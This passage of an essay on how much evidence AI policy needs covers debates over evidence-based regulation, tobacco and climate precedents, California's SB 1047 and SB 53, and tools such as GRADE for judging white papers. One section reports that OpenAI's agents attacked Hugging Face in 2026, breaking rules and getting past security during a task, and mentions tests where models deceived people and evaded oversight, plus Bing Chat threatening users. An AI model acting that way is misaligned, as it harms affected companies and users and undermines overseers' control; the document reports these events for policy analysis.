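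Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new, hard to measure or known mainly to companies. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to record risks, since a plaintiff can use an engineer's email about a danger as evidence against them. If nobody has to document risks, a lack of documents is weak evidence that the risks don't exist.

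As a remedy, they propose 15 measures that would produce information whatever the danger turned out to be. These include government AI institutes, registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, reports on incidents and computing power, and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had given courts the power to compare documents.

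The example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, shows that a good record can mislead. But it is less helpful than it looks, because the failure was partly one of ignoring existing evidence. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights and had warned against the launch.

Effective Altruism Forum user fergusq takes a stricter view in a January 2026 post, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. Stories can make any ending seem natural, fergusq argues, and a forecaster can adjust a model's assumptions until it gives the desired answer. City politicians do this with railway proposals, where supporters and opponents each produce a budget that suits them and ordinary citizens can't find the faults in either. On this view, the narrative and the purpose-built model in *AI 2027* have almost no value as evidence until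 other researchers have tested them. fergusq also argues that results about one thing, such as METR's software tasks, don't establish claims about another, such as AI's progress in every kind of work.

fergusq does not demand peer review either. As a referee for computer science conferences, fergusq thinks that review removes the worst papers and gives laypeople a reasonable rule of thumb, but that the real test is whether a result survives later criticism and replication. Until then, governments could cover hypothetical AI threats in their general emergency planning, as Finland does for other unknown crises, but should not take drastic action aimed specifically at AI.

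One commenter objected that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that limited evidence is different from none. The second point is strong, because the passage fergusq criticises in the 2025 safety report is about acting without "a large body of scientific evidence", not without any evidence. fergusq also argues that a study nobody has scrutinised is probably bad, because journals and conferences reject most submissions. But rejection is only weak evidence that a paper is unsound. The warning about laypeople and complicated models is more convincing, since it took a determined critic to find the mismatch between the text and the code of *AI 2027*.

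### Where the first two positions meet

Much of the dispute between Bommasani's group and its critics disappears once they say which rules they mean. Casper and his co-authors would let thin evidence delay only "substantive" rules, such as bans. Bommasani's group wanted a high standard for "highly committal" policy, which covers similar ground. Neither wants governments to wait for better evidence before asking companies for information. (*Pitfalls* even thanks Bommasani for discussions.)

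Their practical proposals overlap as well. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave the state a set of principles, several of which closely resemble the 15 measures:

| Subject | *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Require assessments by developers and independent outsiders | Make testing more transparent and protect outside evaluators from legal action |
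| Incidents | Require developers to report substantial ones promptly | Require reports from developers, at first on a narrow set of harms, and invite them from users |
| Whistleblowers | Ban retaliation and offer incentives | Protect them |
| Which models to cover | Computing power or cost will do for rules about paperwork | Computing power should be at most a first filter |

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much these requirements would burden developers. *Pitfalls* calls the downside of model registration practically negligible because, at worst, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment, which takes skilled people and access to sensitive systems. Casper and his co-authors reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding of these measures, although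 smaller developers may not have the staff.

### Testing the tobacco comparison

Both sides cite the tobacco industry as a warning. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about smoking and promised more research. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive later wrote.

By then, medical journals had already published strong evidence. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that heavy smoking was much more common among men with lung cancer than among other patients. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reached the same conclusion in the *British Medical Journal* that year. Of the 649 men with lung cancer in their study, two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Journals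 then used outside referees less consistently than they do now, but these papers were prominent, and any official could have read them.

A government that insisted on journal evidence could have acted on smoking in the mid-1950s. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer only in 1964, and that the first federal rule, a one-line warning on packets, came in 1966. In 1965 a cancer doctor was still telling Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The tobacco case shows that an industry can keep demanding stronger proof after good studies have appeared, but it gives much less support for acting before such studies exist.

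Fossil fuels are a better parallel for that purpose, because scientists predicted much of the damage before anyone could measure it. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later modelled future warming, and 63% to 83% of their projections proved accurate. Yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Exxon's projections agreed with those of independent academics and were based on well-tested physics. Forecasts about AI have no comparable theory behind them, so this precedent supports taking models seriously only to the extent that other researchers can test them.

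AI differs from tobacco in other ways too. Doll and Hill could count patients who were already ill, whereas the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. Cigarettes changed little between 1950 and 1960, so old studies still applied, but a trial of AI models can be out of date before its results appear. Smokers can protect themselves by quitting, but people cannot protect themselves from AI's society-wide effects by not using it.

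AI companies also behave differently from tobacco firms, which denied that their products were dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies talk openly about the dangers of AI. Hiscott (2025) acknowledges this in *Smokescreen* but offers the cynical explanation that leaders who stress the risks can present themselves as the only people able to manage them, which could give companies more control over their own regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both silence and candour would then count as signs of self-interest.

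*Pitfalls* makes the more specific complaint that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, that the article did not list. A general note was later added to the article saying that some affiliations were missing. When Bommasani and a larger group restated the argument in 2025, they disclosed individual ties to industry. The 2024 omission was a fault, but it does not refute the argument, and academics without such ties also signed the call.

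### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of this kind of mistake *inductive risk*.

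Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected that scientists could report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Rudner had already answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices made earlier in research. In studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths in rats' livers were cancerous. The more of these growths they classed as cancerous, the more dangerous the chemical looked.

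A journal's standards reflect a balance between publishing false claims and missing true ones, and the right balance for a journal may be wrong for a safety regulator. For instance, the strict threshold for statistical significance in OpenAI's 2024 biology study guarded mainly against false alarms. A lawmaker who waits for evidence that meets a journal's standard adopts the journal's balance between these two errors, often without realising it.

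A simple calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose a rule costs *c* and would prevent a fraction *r* of a harm *H*, if that harm is otherwise going to happen. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of the harm, *p*, is high enough:

*p* > *c* / (*r* × *H*)

If a rule costs 10 and halves a harm of 1,000, it saves 500 when the harm is real, so its expected savings exceed its cost if the probability that the harm is real is above 10/500, or 2%. If the harm is only 40, the rule saves 20 and the probability must exceed 50%. A report that raised an official's estimate of that probability from 1% to 5% would justify the rule in the first case but not the second.

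The same method shows when peer review would change a decision. Suppose a new study warns of the larger harm. With invented numbers, a sound study would give this warning 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, and an unsound one would give it 40% of the time either way. In the earlier example of an imaginary journal, a refereed paper was 67% likely to be sound and an unreviewed one 50%. An official who initially thought the danger 1.1% likely would raise that estimate to 2.2% if the study was refereed and 1.8% if it wasn't, and this difference would change the decision. Peer review would matter in this way only to officials whose initial estimate was between about 1.0% and 1.2%.

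### Invented probabilities and irreversible costs

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. *Pitfalls* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against. As fergusq puts it, made-up numbers are still made up after they go through a model. If honest estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the 2% threshold falls inside that range, so the calculation can't settle the question.

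The method is also easy to abuse. If somebody imagines a harm of a million instead of 1,000, the rule is justified at a probability of 0.002%, which almost any frightening story can reach. A partial defence is to lower estimates that have little evidence behind them, especially for dangers people singled out because their estimates were unusually high. Advocates should be equally doubtful about the benefits of their rule. For a harm of 1,000, if the rule prevents 5% of the harm instead of half, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. Evidence that a remedy works can therefore matter as much as evidence of the danger, though it gets less attention in the debate about AI.

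Costs can also be hard to reverse. If a rule costs 10 a year and stays in force for ten years after people discover it was unnecessary, it has cost 100, which again raises the threshold to 20%. Repeal is harder because regulations create agencies, compliance departments and companies that benefit from keeping competitors out.

The effects of delay can be just as hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example. Researchers had been warning about poor security for years when a student's experimental program spread out of control in 1988 and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its designs were in wide use and much harder to change. This doesn't establish that early regulation would have produced better designs.

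### When waiting pays

Waiting has value if lawmakers will learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 3% probability that the harm of 1,000 is coming, and the same rule costs 10 and halves the harm. If the harm is coming, there is a 20% chance that it arrives within a year, before a delayed rule could help.

| Choice | Expected benefit, less costs |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt it | 2 |
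| Spend 1 on gathering evidence, learn the truth in a year, and adopt the rule only if the harm is real | 10.8 |

Gathering evidence is the best choice here because it avoids a 97% chance of imposing an unnecessary rule. Waiting without gathering evidence is the worst. This comparison is the strongest argument for the measures that Bommasani's group and *Pitfalls* both support, and it holds even if catastrophe is unlikely.

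The result changes if the harm is likely to come soon. With an 80% chance that it arrives in the first year, gathering evidence is worth only 1.9, and adopting the rule now is better. The example also assumes that a year of research reveals the truth, which is optimistic. The laboratory trial of novices, for instance, did not settle its main question.

Lawmakers could compromise by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger a rule. Transformer, an AI policy publication, recommends "if-then commitments", which require a developer to apply certain protections if its model has a certain dangerous ability. For example, a developer whose model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons would have to show that determined users could not get that advice, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can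 still agree on what to do if it does.

Such a commitment works only if tests detect the ability in time and someone enforces the response. Transformer argues that governments should require developers to make and keep commitments, but should not yet write the details into law, because too little is known about which abilities to test for. It adds that a legislature that waits until a model crosses the threshold might then take two years to pass a bill. Waiting for a journal to confirm the test result would add to the delay, so an outside evaluator who can repeat the test quickly would usually be more useful than a referee.

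### California's bill, report and law

California had much of this debate in public over SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would have restricted releases as well as requiring information.

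Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he accepted that the state might need its own approach but said that this "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he thought the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

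Evidence was only one of Newsom's reasons for the veto. He objected that the bill covered large, expensive models even when nobody used them in risky settings, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported, and that it could give the public false confidence by ignoring smaller ones. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks.

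Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a report on the subject. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version in June. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, did not endorse or oppose any bill. Besides observed harm and refereed research, they accepted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as evidence. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The comparison makes AI research look more reliable than it is, since physicists could make that prediction from well-tested theory, and the report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

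In practice, the report relied heavily on what companies had published about their own models. It concluded that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons had grown since the March draft. It cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. As with the International AI Safety Report, a rule limiting sources to refereed research would have excluded these statements, though the California report also recommended that outsiders verify companies' claims.

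Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and report on the results when they release a new model. Developers must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

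SB 53 is mostly the sort of process rule that *Pitfalls* recommends. It does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require an independent audit. Its provisions on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers follow the California report, but it departs from the report by relying mainly on computing power and company revenue to decide who is covered. It also only partly addresses one of the report's main concerns, because companies may redact trade secrets and don't have to let outsiders check their claims.

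### What the Hugging Face attack added

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, critics could fairly say that an AI system attacking a company on its own initiative was hypothetical. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that it could happen. A year earlier, the California report had described tests in which models deceived people and evaded oversight, but noted that the effects were still harmless.

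The attack is strong evidence that groups of agents will break rules and get past security when trying to complete a task. It provides almost no evidence about biological weapons, and it doesn't show that AI could permanently escape human control. It would probably satisfy fergusq's demand for evidence on hacking, but not on extinction. The detailed evidence came from unrefereed reports, much sooner than most journals could have published it.

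The Hugging Face attack also exposed a possible gap in SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack might qualify because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, but a company could argue that it does not. Although the law was intended to produce evidence, it may therefore let developers decide whether to report incidents like this one to the state.

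## How should a reader weigh a particular white paper?

A reader should weigh a white paper one claim at a time. The same document can contain a sound measurement, a misreading of the law and a recommendation that nobody has costed, and a single verdict on the whole paper would hide those differences. Three existing tools help: a checklist for grey literature, a medical system for rating evidence, and a set of questions about AI tests from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere. None of them covers AI governance by itself, but a reader can combine them into one procedure:

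1. Write down the claims that matter to the decision, and what kind of claim each one is.
2. Check who wrote the paper, when, by what method and with whose money.
3. Follow each claim back to its first source, and count how many separate sources there really are.
4. Compare what the paper claims with what the researchers tested.
5. Apply the test that suits the kind of claim.
6. Look for a reproduction or an expert critique.
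7. Decide how confident to be, given all the evidence on the question, and choose words to match.

### A checklist for grey literature

The *AACODS Checklist* (Tyndall, 2010) takes its name from its six headings: authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The reader answers the questions under each heading with yes, no or a question mark, and there is no passing score. The table gives some of the questions, with ways an AI governance paper could satisfy them and still mislead.

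| Heading | What the reader asks | How a paper can pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is the author qualified and the organisation reputable? Do others cite them? | A respected computer scientist writes about trade law |
| Accuracy | Does the paper state a method and keep to it? Do credible sources support it? | The sources are credible but make a weaker claim |
| Coverage | Does the paper state its limits? | The limits are in the methods section but missing from the summary |
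| Objectivity | Is the author's standpoint clear, and the presentation balanced? | A weak argument gets as much space as a strong one |
| Date | Is there a clear date? Does the bibliography include key recent work? | The paper is new but the model it tests is old |
| Significance | Does the paper add something, or strengthen or refute a current position? | People cite the paper because it is alarming |

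Peer review is only one of 11 questions under accuracy. Another concerns second-hand material, such as a policy brief about a technical report. The reader should check the brief against the report to see whether it interprets it fairly.

The checklist, like the International AI Safety Report's indicators of quality, offers little protection against false data. The disavowed MIT preprint would have earned a yes under almost every heading, while the LessWrong critic who checked the citations on chatbots and bioweapons would have done badly on authority because the post was pseudonymous. A reader who counted the yeses would have wrongly trusted the preprint over the critic. Reputation is also a poorer guide in AI governance than in medicine, because some of the most influential institutes are only a few years old.

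### Rating all the evidence on a question

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for deciding how much confidence a whole body of evidence deserves. Over 100 organisations use it, including the World Health Organization, according to *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies of an intervention starts at low, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain. Reviewers then look for the five reasons for lowering the rating that *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists:

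| Reason for less confidence | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies | Graders know which participants used a chatbot |
| Imprecision | Too little data | A trial is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree without a good explanation | Two similar trials of the same model point in opposite directions |
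| Indirectness | The people, tools or outcomes differ from those that matter | Researchers test students, but the decision concerns terrorists |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | A developer releases only its reassuring tests |

Three things can also raise confidence in the evidence: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and a situation in which any remaining bias would have made the effect look smaller. As an example of the third, suppose hospitals use an AI system mainly for their sickest patients, and those patients still die less often than others. The comparison is biased against the system, so the benefit is probably real.

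The laboratory trial of novices shows how ratings fall. Because it was randomised, its evidence on whether language models help beginners with such work starts with a rating of high. It loses a level for imprecision, because so few people completed the tasks, and another for indirectness, because developers have since released stronger models. The resulting rating of low describes confidence in the evidence, so the threat could still be serious.

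Guyatt and colleagues rate studies without a comparison group lower still, almost always as "very low", and the 2023 classroom exercise on pandemics would get that rating. They make an exception for harms that happen only to people who receive a treatment. One study of more than 97,000 patients found that colonoscopy caused bleeding in 1.64 of every 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85. It needed no control group because these injuries hardly ever happen spontaneously within a given month. Similarly, nobody needs a control group to conclude that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a control group is essential for showing that AI makes an existing danger worse.

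GRADE still depends on judgement. In three medical reviews, one team classed a study as at high risk of bias if it had a single serious flaw, another required two and the third required three. Guyatt and colleagues, who describe these reviews, consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

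The main limitation of evidence-rating systems such as GRADE for AI governance is that governments can rarely randomise laws. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence gave a similar reason in 2013 for not using GRADE on complex public health measures, according to *Use of the GRADE approach in health policymaking and evaluation*, though it adopted the system for its public health guidelines from 2014. *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* (Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of unconditional cash payments to people affected by disasters. The review found no high-quality evidence, and every study concerned droughts, which give much more warning than most disasters. A UN summit in 2016 nevertheless called for cash to be the default form of help, partly because it is quick and fairly easy to deliver. A low evidence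 rating wouldn't settle what to do about an AI law either.

### What was claimed, and what was tested?

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a *criterion*, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a *construct*, which they can't, such as intelligence. A high score on a standard mathematics test is therefore good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but a high score on Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't establish that it is intelligent.

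A reader can check whether a test supports a claim by considering five kinds of validity. Suppose a company claims that its model can advise tenants about their rights, and offers a test score as proof. *Content* validity depends on whether the test covers the problems tenants have, such as evictions and deposits. *Criterion* validity depends on whether the scores agree with an established standard, perhaps the judgement of housing lawyers. *Construct* validity requires the test to measure legal judgement, not just memory of statutes. *External* validity requires the model to do as well with real tenants, who may leave out important facts. *Consequential* validity concerns what happens when people rely on the score, including whether some groups lose out.

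Asking the same questions of *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) shows how people could misread its scores. The instrument scores how strongly a policy emphasises aims such as safety, national security and civil rights. Its designers state that it does not assess whether a policy would work. If a campaign group announced that a bill had "scored highest for safety", the score could be correct and still lead almost every reader to assume that the bill would do the most to improve safety.

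Stanford's questions apply to the test result as reported, so they won't help a reader detect invented data, a programming error or an embarrassing test that a company left out. They are also of little use when a paper contains no test, as is common in work on law and institutions.

### Different claims need different tests

For a measurement, the reader should look at the design, the controls and the data. It also helps to know how many people or companies the researchers approached and how many took part. For example, a white paper might report that 80% of companies had suffered an AI incident because 40 of the 50 that replied said so. If the researchers had written to 1,000 companies, the true share among them could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. A claim about cause also needs a suitable comparison, and it is more convincing if the researchers chose their main outcome before seeing the results.

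A forecast needs a probability, a date and an event that people can later recognise. "AI may soon transform cyberattacks" has none of these, so nobody can ever show that it was wrong. If the forecaster has a record, a reader can score it with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 90% probability to each of ten events, of which seven happened, scores 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. Answering 70% every time would have scored 0.21. When a forecast comes from a model, the reader should also ask how much the forecast changes when the most doubtful assumption is changed. *Developing WHO guidelines* discusses rating health models under GRADE, and GRADE's criterion of indirectness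 is useful here because a model fitted to the past may not describe the future.

The surest way to test a legal analysis is to read the provision it cites. The reader should check that the text is current, is in force, and applies to the companies and countries in question. A bill, a regulator's guidance and a court ruling have different legal force, but white papers sometimes call them all "rules".

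An argument is easiest to judge when the reader writes it out as premises and a conclusion. One example is the argument that aircraft need a certificate before they fly, that advanced AI could kill as many people as an air crash, and that AI models therefore need a certificate before release. It depends on the unstated premise that inspectors have tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Aviation inspectors have reasonably good tests. If AI inspectors don't, the conclusion doesn't follow, though a different argument might still support it.

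A policy proposal should include a cost estimate, an account of who would carry it out, and a precedent. It also needs evidence that the remedy works, not just that the problem exists. According to *Core GRADE 7*, writers of medical guidelines generally make a strong recommendation only when the evidence deserves high or moderate confidence, and otherwise make it conditional. A white paper that recommends a licensing system "urgently" on low-quality evidence may be right, but it should explain why the stakes justify acting anyway.

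### When a reproduction is better than a referee

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries with public debts above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper in arguments for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the figure and obtained Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. In 2013 he and two colleagues reported that a formula had left out five countries, and that choices about which years to include and how to weight each country had affected the result even more. They calculated that these countries had grown by an average of 2.2% a year. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error but defended their other choices, and pointed out that growth was still slower at high levels of debt.

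Herndon needed the file to find that formula, so no referee could have found it by reading the paper alone. A policy adviser can also read a published reproduction, while most journal referees' reports are not public.

How much a reproduction proves depends on what the second team repeats. Rerunning the same code on the same data can catch a programming error or a mismatch between the text and the model, as with *AI 2027*, but it can't show that the data are genuine. Collecting new data is a much harder test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rerun succeeds for 95% of sound results and 40% of unsound ones, while a repeat with new data succeeds for 80% and 10%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a result is sound should be 70% confident after a successful rerun, hardly more than the 67% after acceptance by the imaginary journal in the earlier example. After a successful repeat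 with new data, the reader should be 89% confident.

Open data and code allow such checks but don't show that anyone has done them. Even an unused repository counts modestly in a paper's favour, because its authors risk embarrassment if they are wrong. Referees remain more useful for finding faults in a study's design, such as the lack of a control group, because rerunning the study repeats the fault.

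### Choosing between experts

An adviser may hear opposite answers to a technical question from two well-qualified people. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) describes five sources of evidence a novice might use to choose between them: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

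Novices have difficulty judging experts' arguments directly because the premises are often technical, but they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. However, fluent answers may reflect practice at debating rather than expertise. The number of experts who agree is misleading if they merely repeat one another, as a guru's followers do. Goldman would not expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Credentials ultimately reflect the approval of established members of a field, so they help little if the whole field shares a mistake.

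Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that everyone in a field shares is much harder for an outsider to see. Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. Only a specialist can predict today an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. But novices can seldom find such a record when they need one.

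Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that these tests fail in the disputes where people need them most. A well-prepared industry advocate can outperform a real expert who debates badly, and each side can accuse the other of bias. Scientists also have to rely on one another's work, so it takes specialist knowledge to tell whether their agreement is suspiciously close. Levy accepts that people use the tests, but thinks the tests mostly extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones, so they don't help people who already trust the wrong sources.

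Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so an adviser learns little about that question by comparing their credentials. A particular white paper is easier to judge, because it usually contains many statements that a non-specialist can check, which Goldman would call *exoteric*. The adviser can see whether a footnote supports its sentence, whether a law is still in force and whether the percentages add up. If two of the first five checks fail, the adviser has reason to distrust the technical sections as well. Five successes are less informative, since a skilled advocate can also get the footnotes right. For the technical sections, it is better to ask a specialist whom neither side chose a narrow question, such as whether the control group was adequate.

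### Three papers that repeat one study

Suppose an official gives a claim a 50% probability and then reads three white papers that support it. All three rely on the same study, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and add no evidence of their own. The official should count the study once, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

An official who starts from even odds and treats the papers as three independent studies will multiply the odds by 3 for each paper. That gives odds of 27 to 1, which puts the chance of being wrong at less than 4% when it should be 25%.

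Goldman proves the point for any two sources. Call them *A* and *B*. The likelihood ratio of both together is

P(*A* | true) / P(*A* | false) × P(*B* | *A*, true) / P(*B* | *A*, false)

The first fraction is the strength of *A* alone. The second is how much more likely *B* is to agree with *A* when the claim is true than when it is false. If *B* copies *A*, it agrees whether or not the claim is true, so the second fraction is 1 and *B* adds nothing. The same holds for a think tank that repeats only 80% of another institute's claims, if it repeats true and false ones at the same rate.

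A paper that checks the study is stronger evidence than one that only cites it. Suppose a second paper reanalyses the data, and such a reanalysis would support the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Dividing 90 by 60 gives 1.5, so the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and the official can be 82% confident in the claim. The reader therefore needs to find out what each paper added.

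### Following a figure to its first source

To trace a claim, a reader starts with the exact sentence and its citation, then opens the cited document and looks for the claim there. If that document cites another, the reader continues until reaching the people who collected the data, made the forecast or passed the law. The reader then compares the original with the claim: who or what was studied, how it was measured, when, and with what qualifications. If the citations end in a dead link or an offhand remark, or if two reports cite each other, the claim is unsupported. Finally, the reader searches for later corrections and critiques.

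In the Stanford brief, for example, Salaudeen and colleagues describe GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, and report that even experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. They link to the 2023 paper by David Rein and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, so a reader can easily check the figure. The paper's abstract gives 65%, but for experts who had a doctorate or were still studying for one. It also gives a figure of 74%, which discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards.

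The brief's figure is close enough to show that the questions are hard. It would not be close enough for a law that defined "expert level" by the benchmark, because a model that scored 70% would be above the expert level on one figure and below it on the other.

### The Stanford brief, from start to finish

The rest of the brief is a good place to apply the whole procedure, since Salaudeen and colleagues want policymakers to hold AI companies to standards that the brief should also meet. Four of the brief's claims matter to a policymaker: that GPQA cannot support claims about general reasoning, that exaggerated claims are already driving misguided decisions, that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, and that developers should face a new requirement.

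Under the AACODS headings, the brief does well on authority and date. Its four authors are AI researchers at MIT, Stanford and Cornell, and it is dated September 2025. They state that it concentrates on claims about what models can do. It has no funding statement, and it promotes the authors' own framework, so a reader should expect them to be enthusiastic about the framework's benefits. The brief summarises a longer May 2025 preprint by the same team, so an adviser should count the two as one source.

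The argument about GPQA is the strongest part of the paper. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so a high score doesn't establish an ability to reason about law or philosophy. Anyone can check those premises, and the conclusion doesn't depend on unpublished data, so peer review would add little to it.

The brief is less convincing where it approves of GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues say the benchmark's results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, but give no figures. Later they list correlations with real graduate exams among the evidence that a claim about general reasoning would still need. They call their ratings of the benchmark subjective, and the brief gives no rule for when a kind of validity earns approval, caution or rejection. A cautious adviser could test the ratings with little effort by asking two colleagues to rate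 GPQA separately and comparing the results.

The claim about misguided decisions holds up poorly against Stanford's own three questions. The summary states as fact that the gap between tests and claims "is driving misguided policy decisions and investment choices". Supporting that would require at least one example of a decision that went wrong because somebody misread a benchmark, but the brief names no such policy or investment decision. Its policy discussion is more careful, warning that poor benchmarks *could* lead to false security or unnecessary restrictions. In GRADE's terms there is no body of evidence to rate, so the adviser should treat the stronger version as the authors' opinion.

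According to the brief, Article 51 of the AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify levels of risk. That claim needs a correction, because the article allows the use of benchmarks but sets no benchmark score. A general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The only numerical threshold is for training computation, so a model could enter the category without anyone having run a benchmark.

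Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that developers should have to state which claims their tests of an AI system support, and why, before anyone uses it in a critical field such as healthcare. They don't estimate the cost. Writing the statement would cost little, but the government would need people able to judge it, and the brief doesn't identify who they would be. The brief also gives no precedent, although American employment law has one. Under the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, an employer whose hiring test has an adverse impact on some group generally has to show that the test is valid, using evidence of content, criterion or construct validity. This precedent makes the proposal look feasible, but it also suggests that companies would need specialists to produce the evidence and that some disputes would end in court.

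An adviser could safely use the brief's argument about GPQA, should cite the AI Act directly for the law, and could present the recommendation as a promising but uncosted idea. The brief is more than a year old, so it would be worth checking whether companies still rely on GPQA before mentioning it to a minister.

### Wording for a briefing

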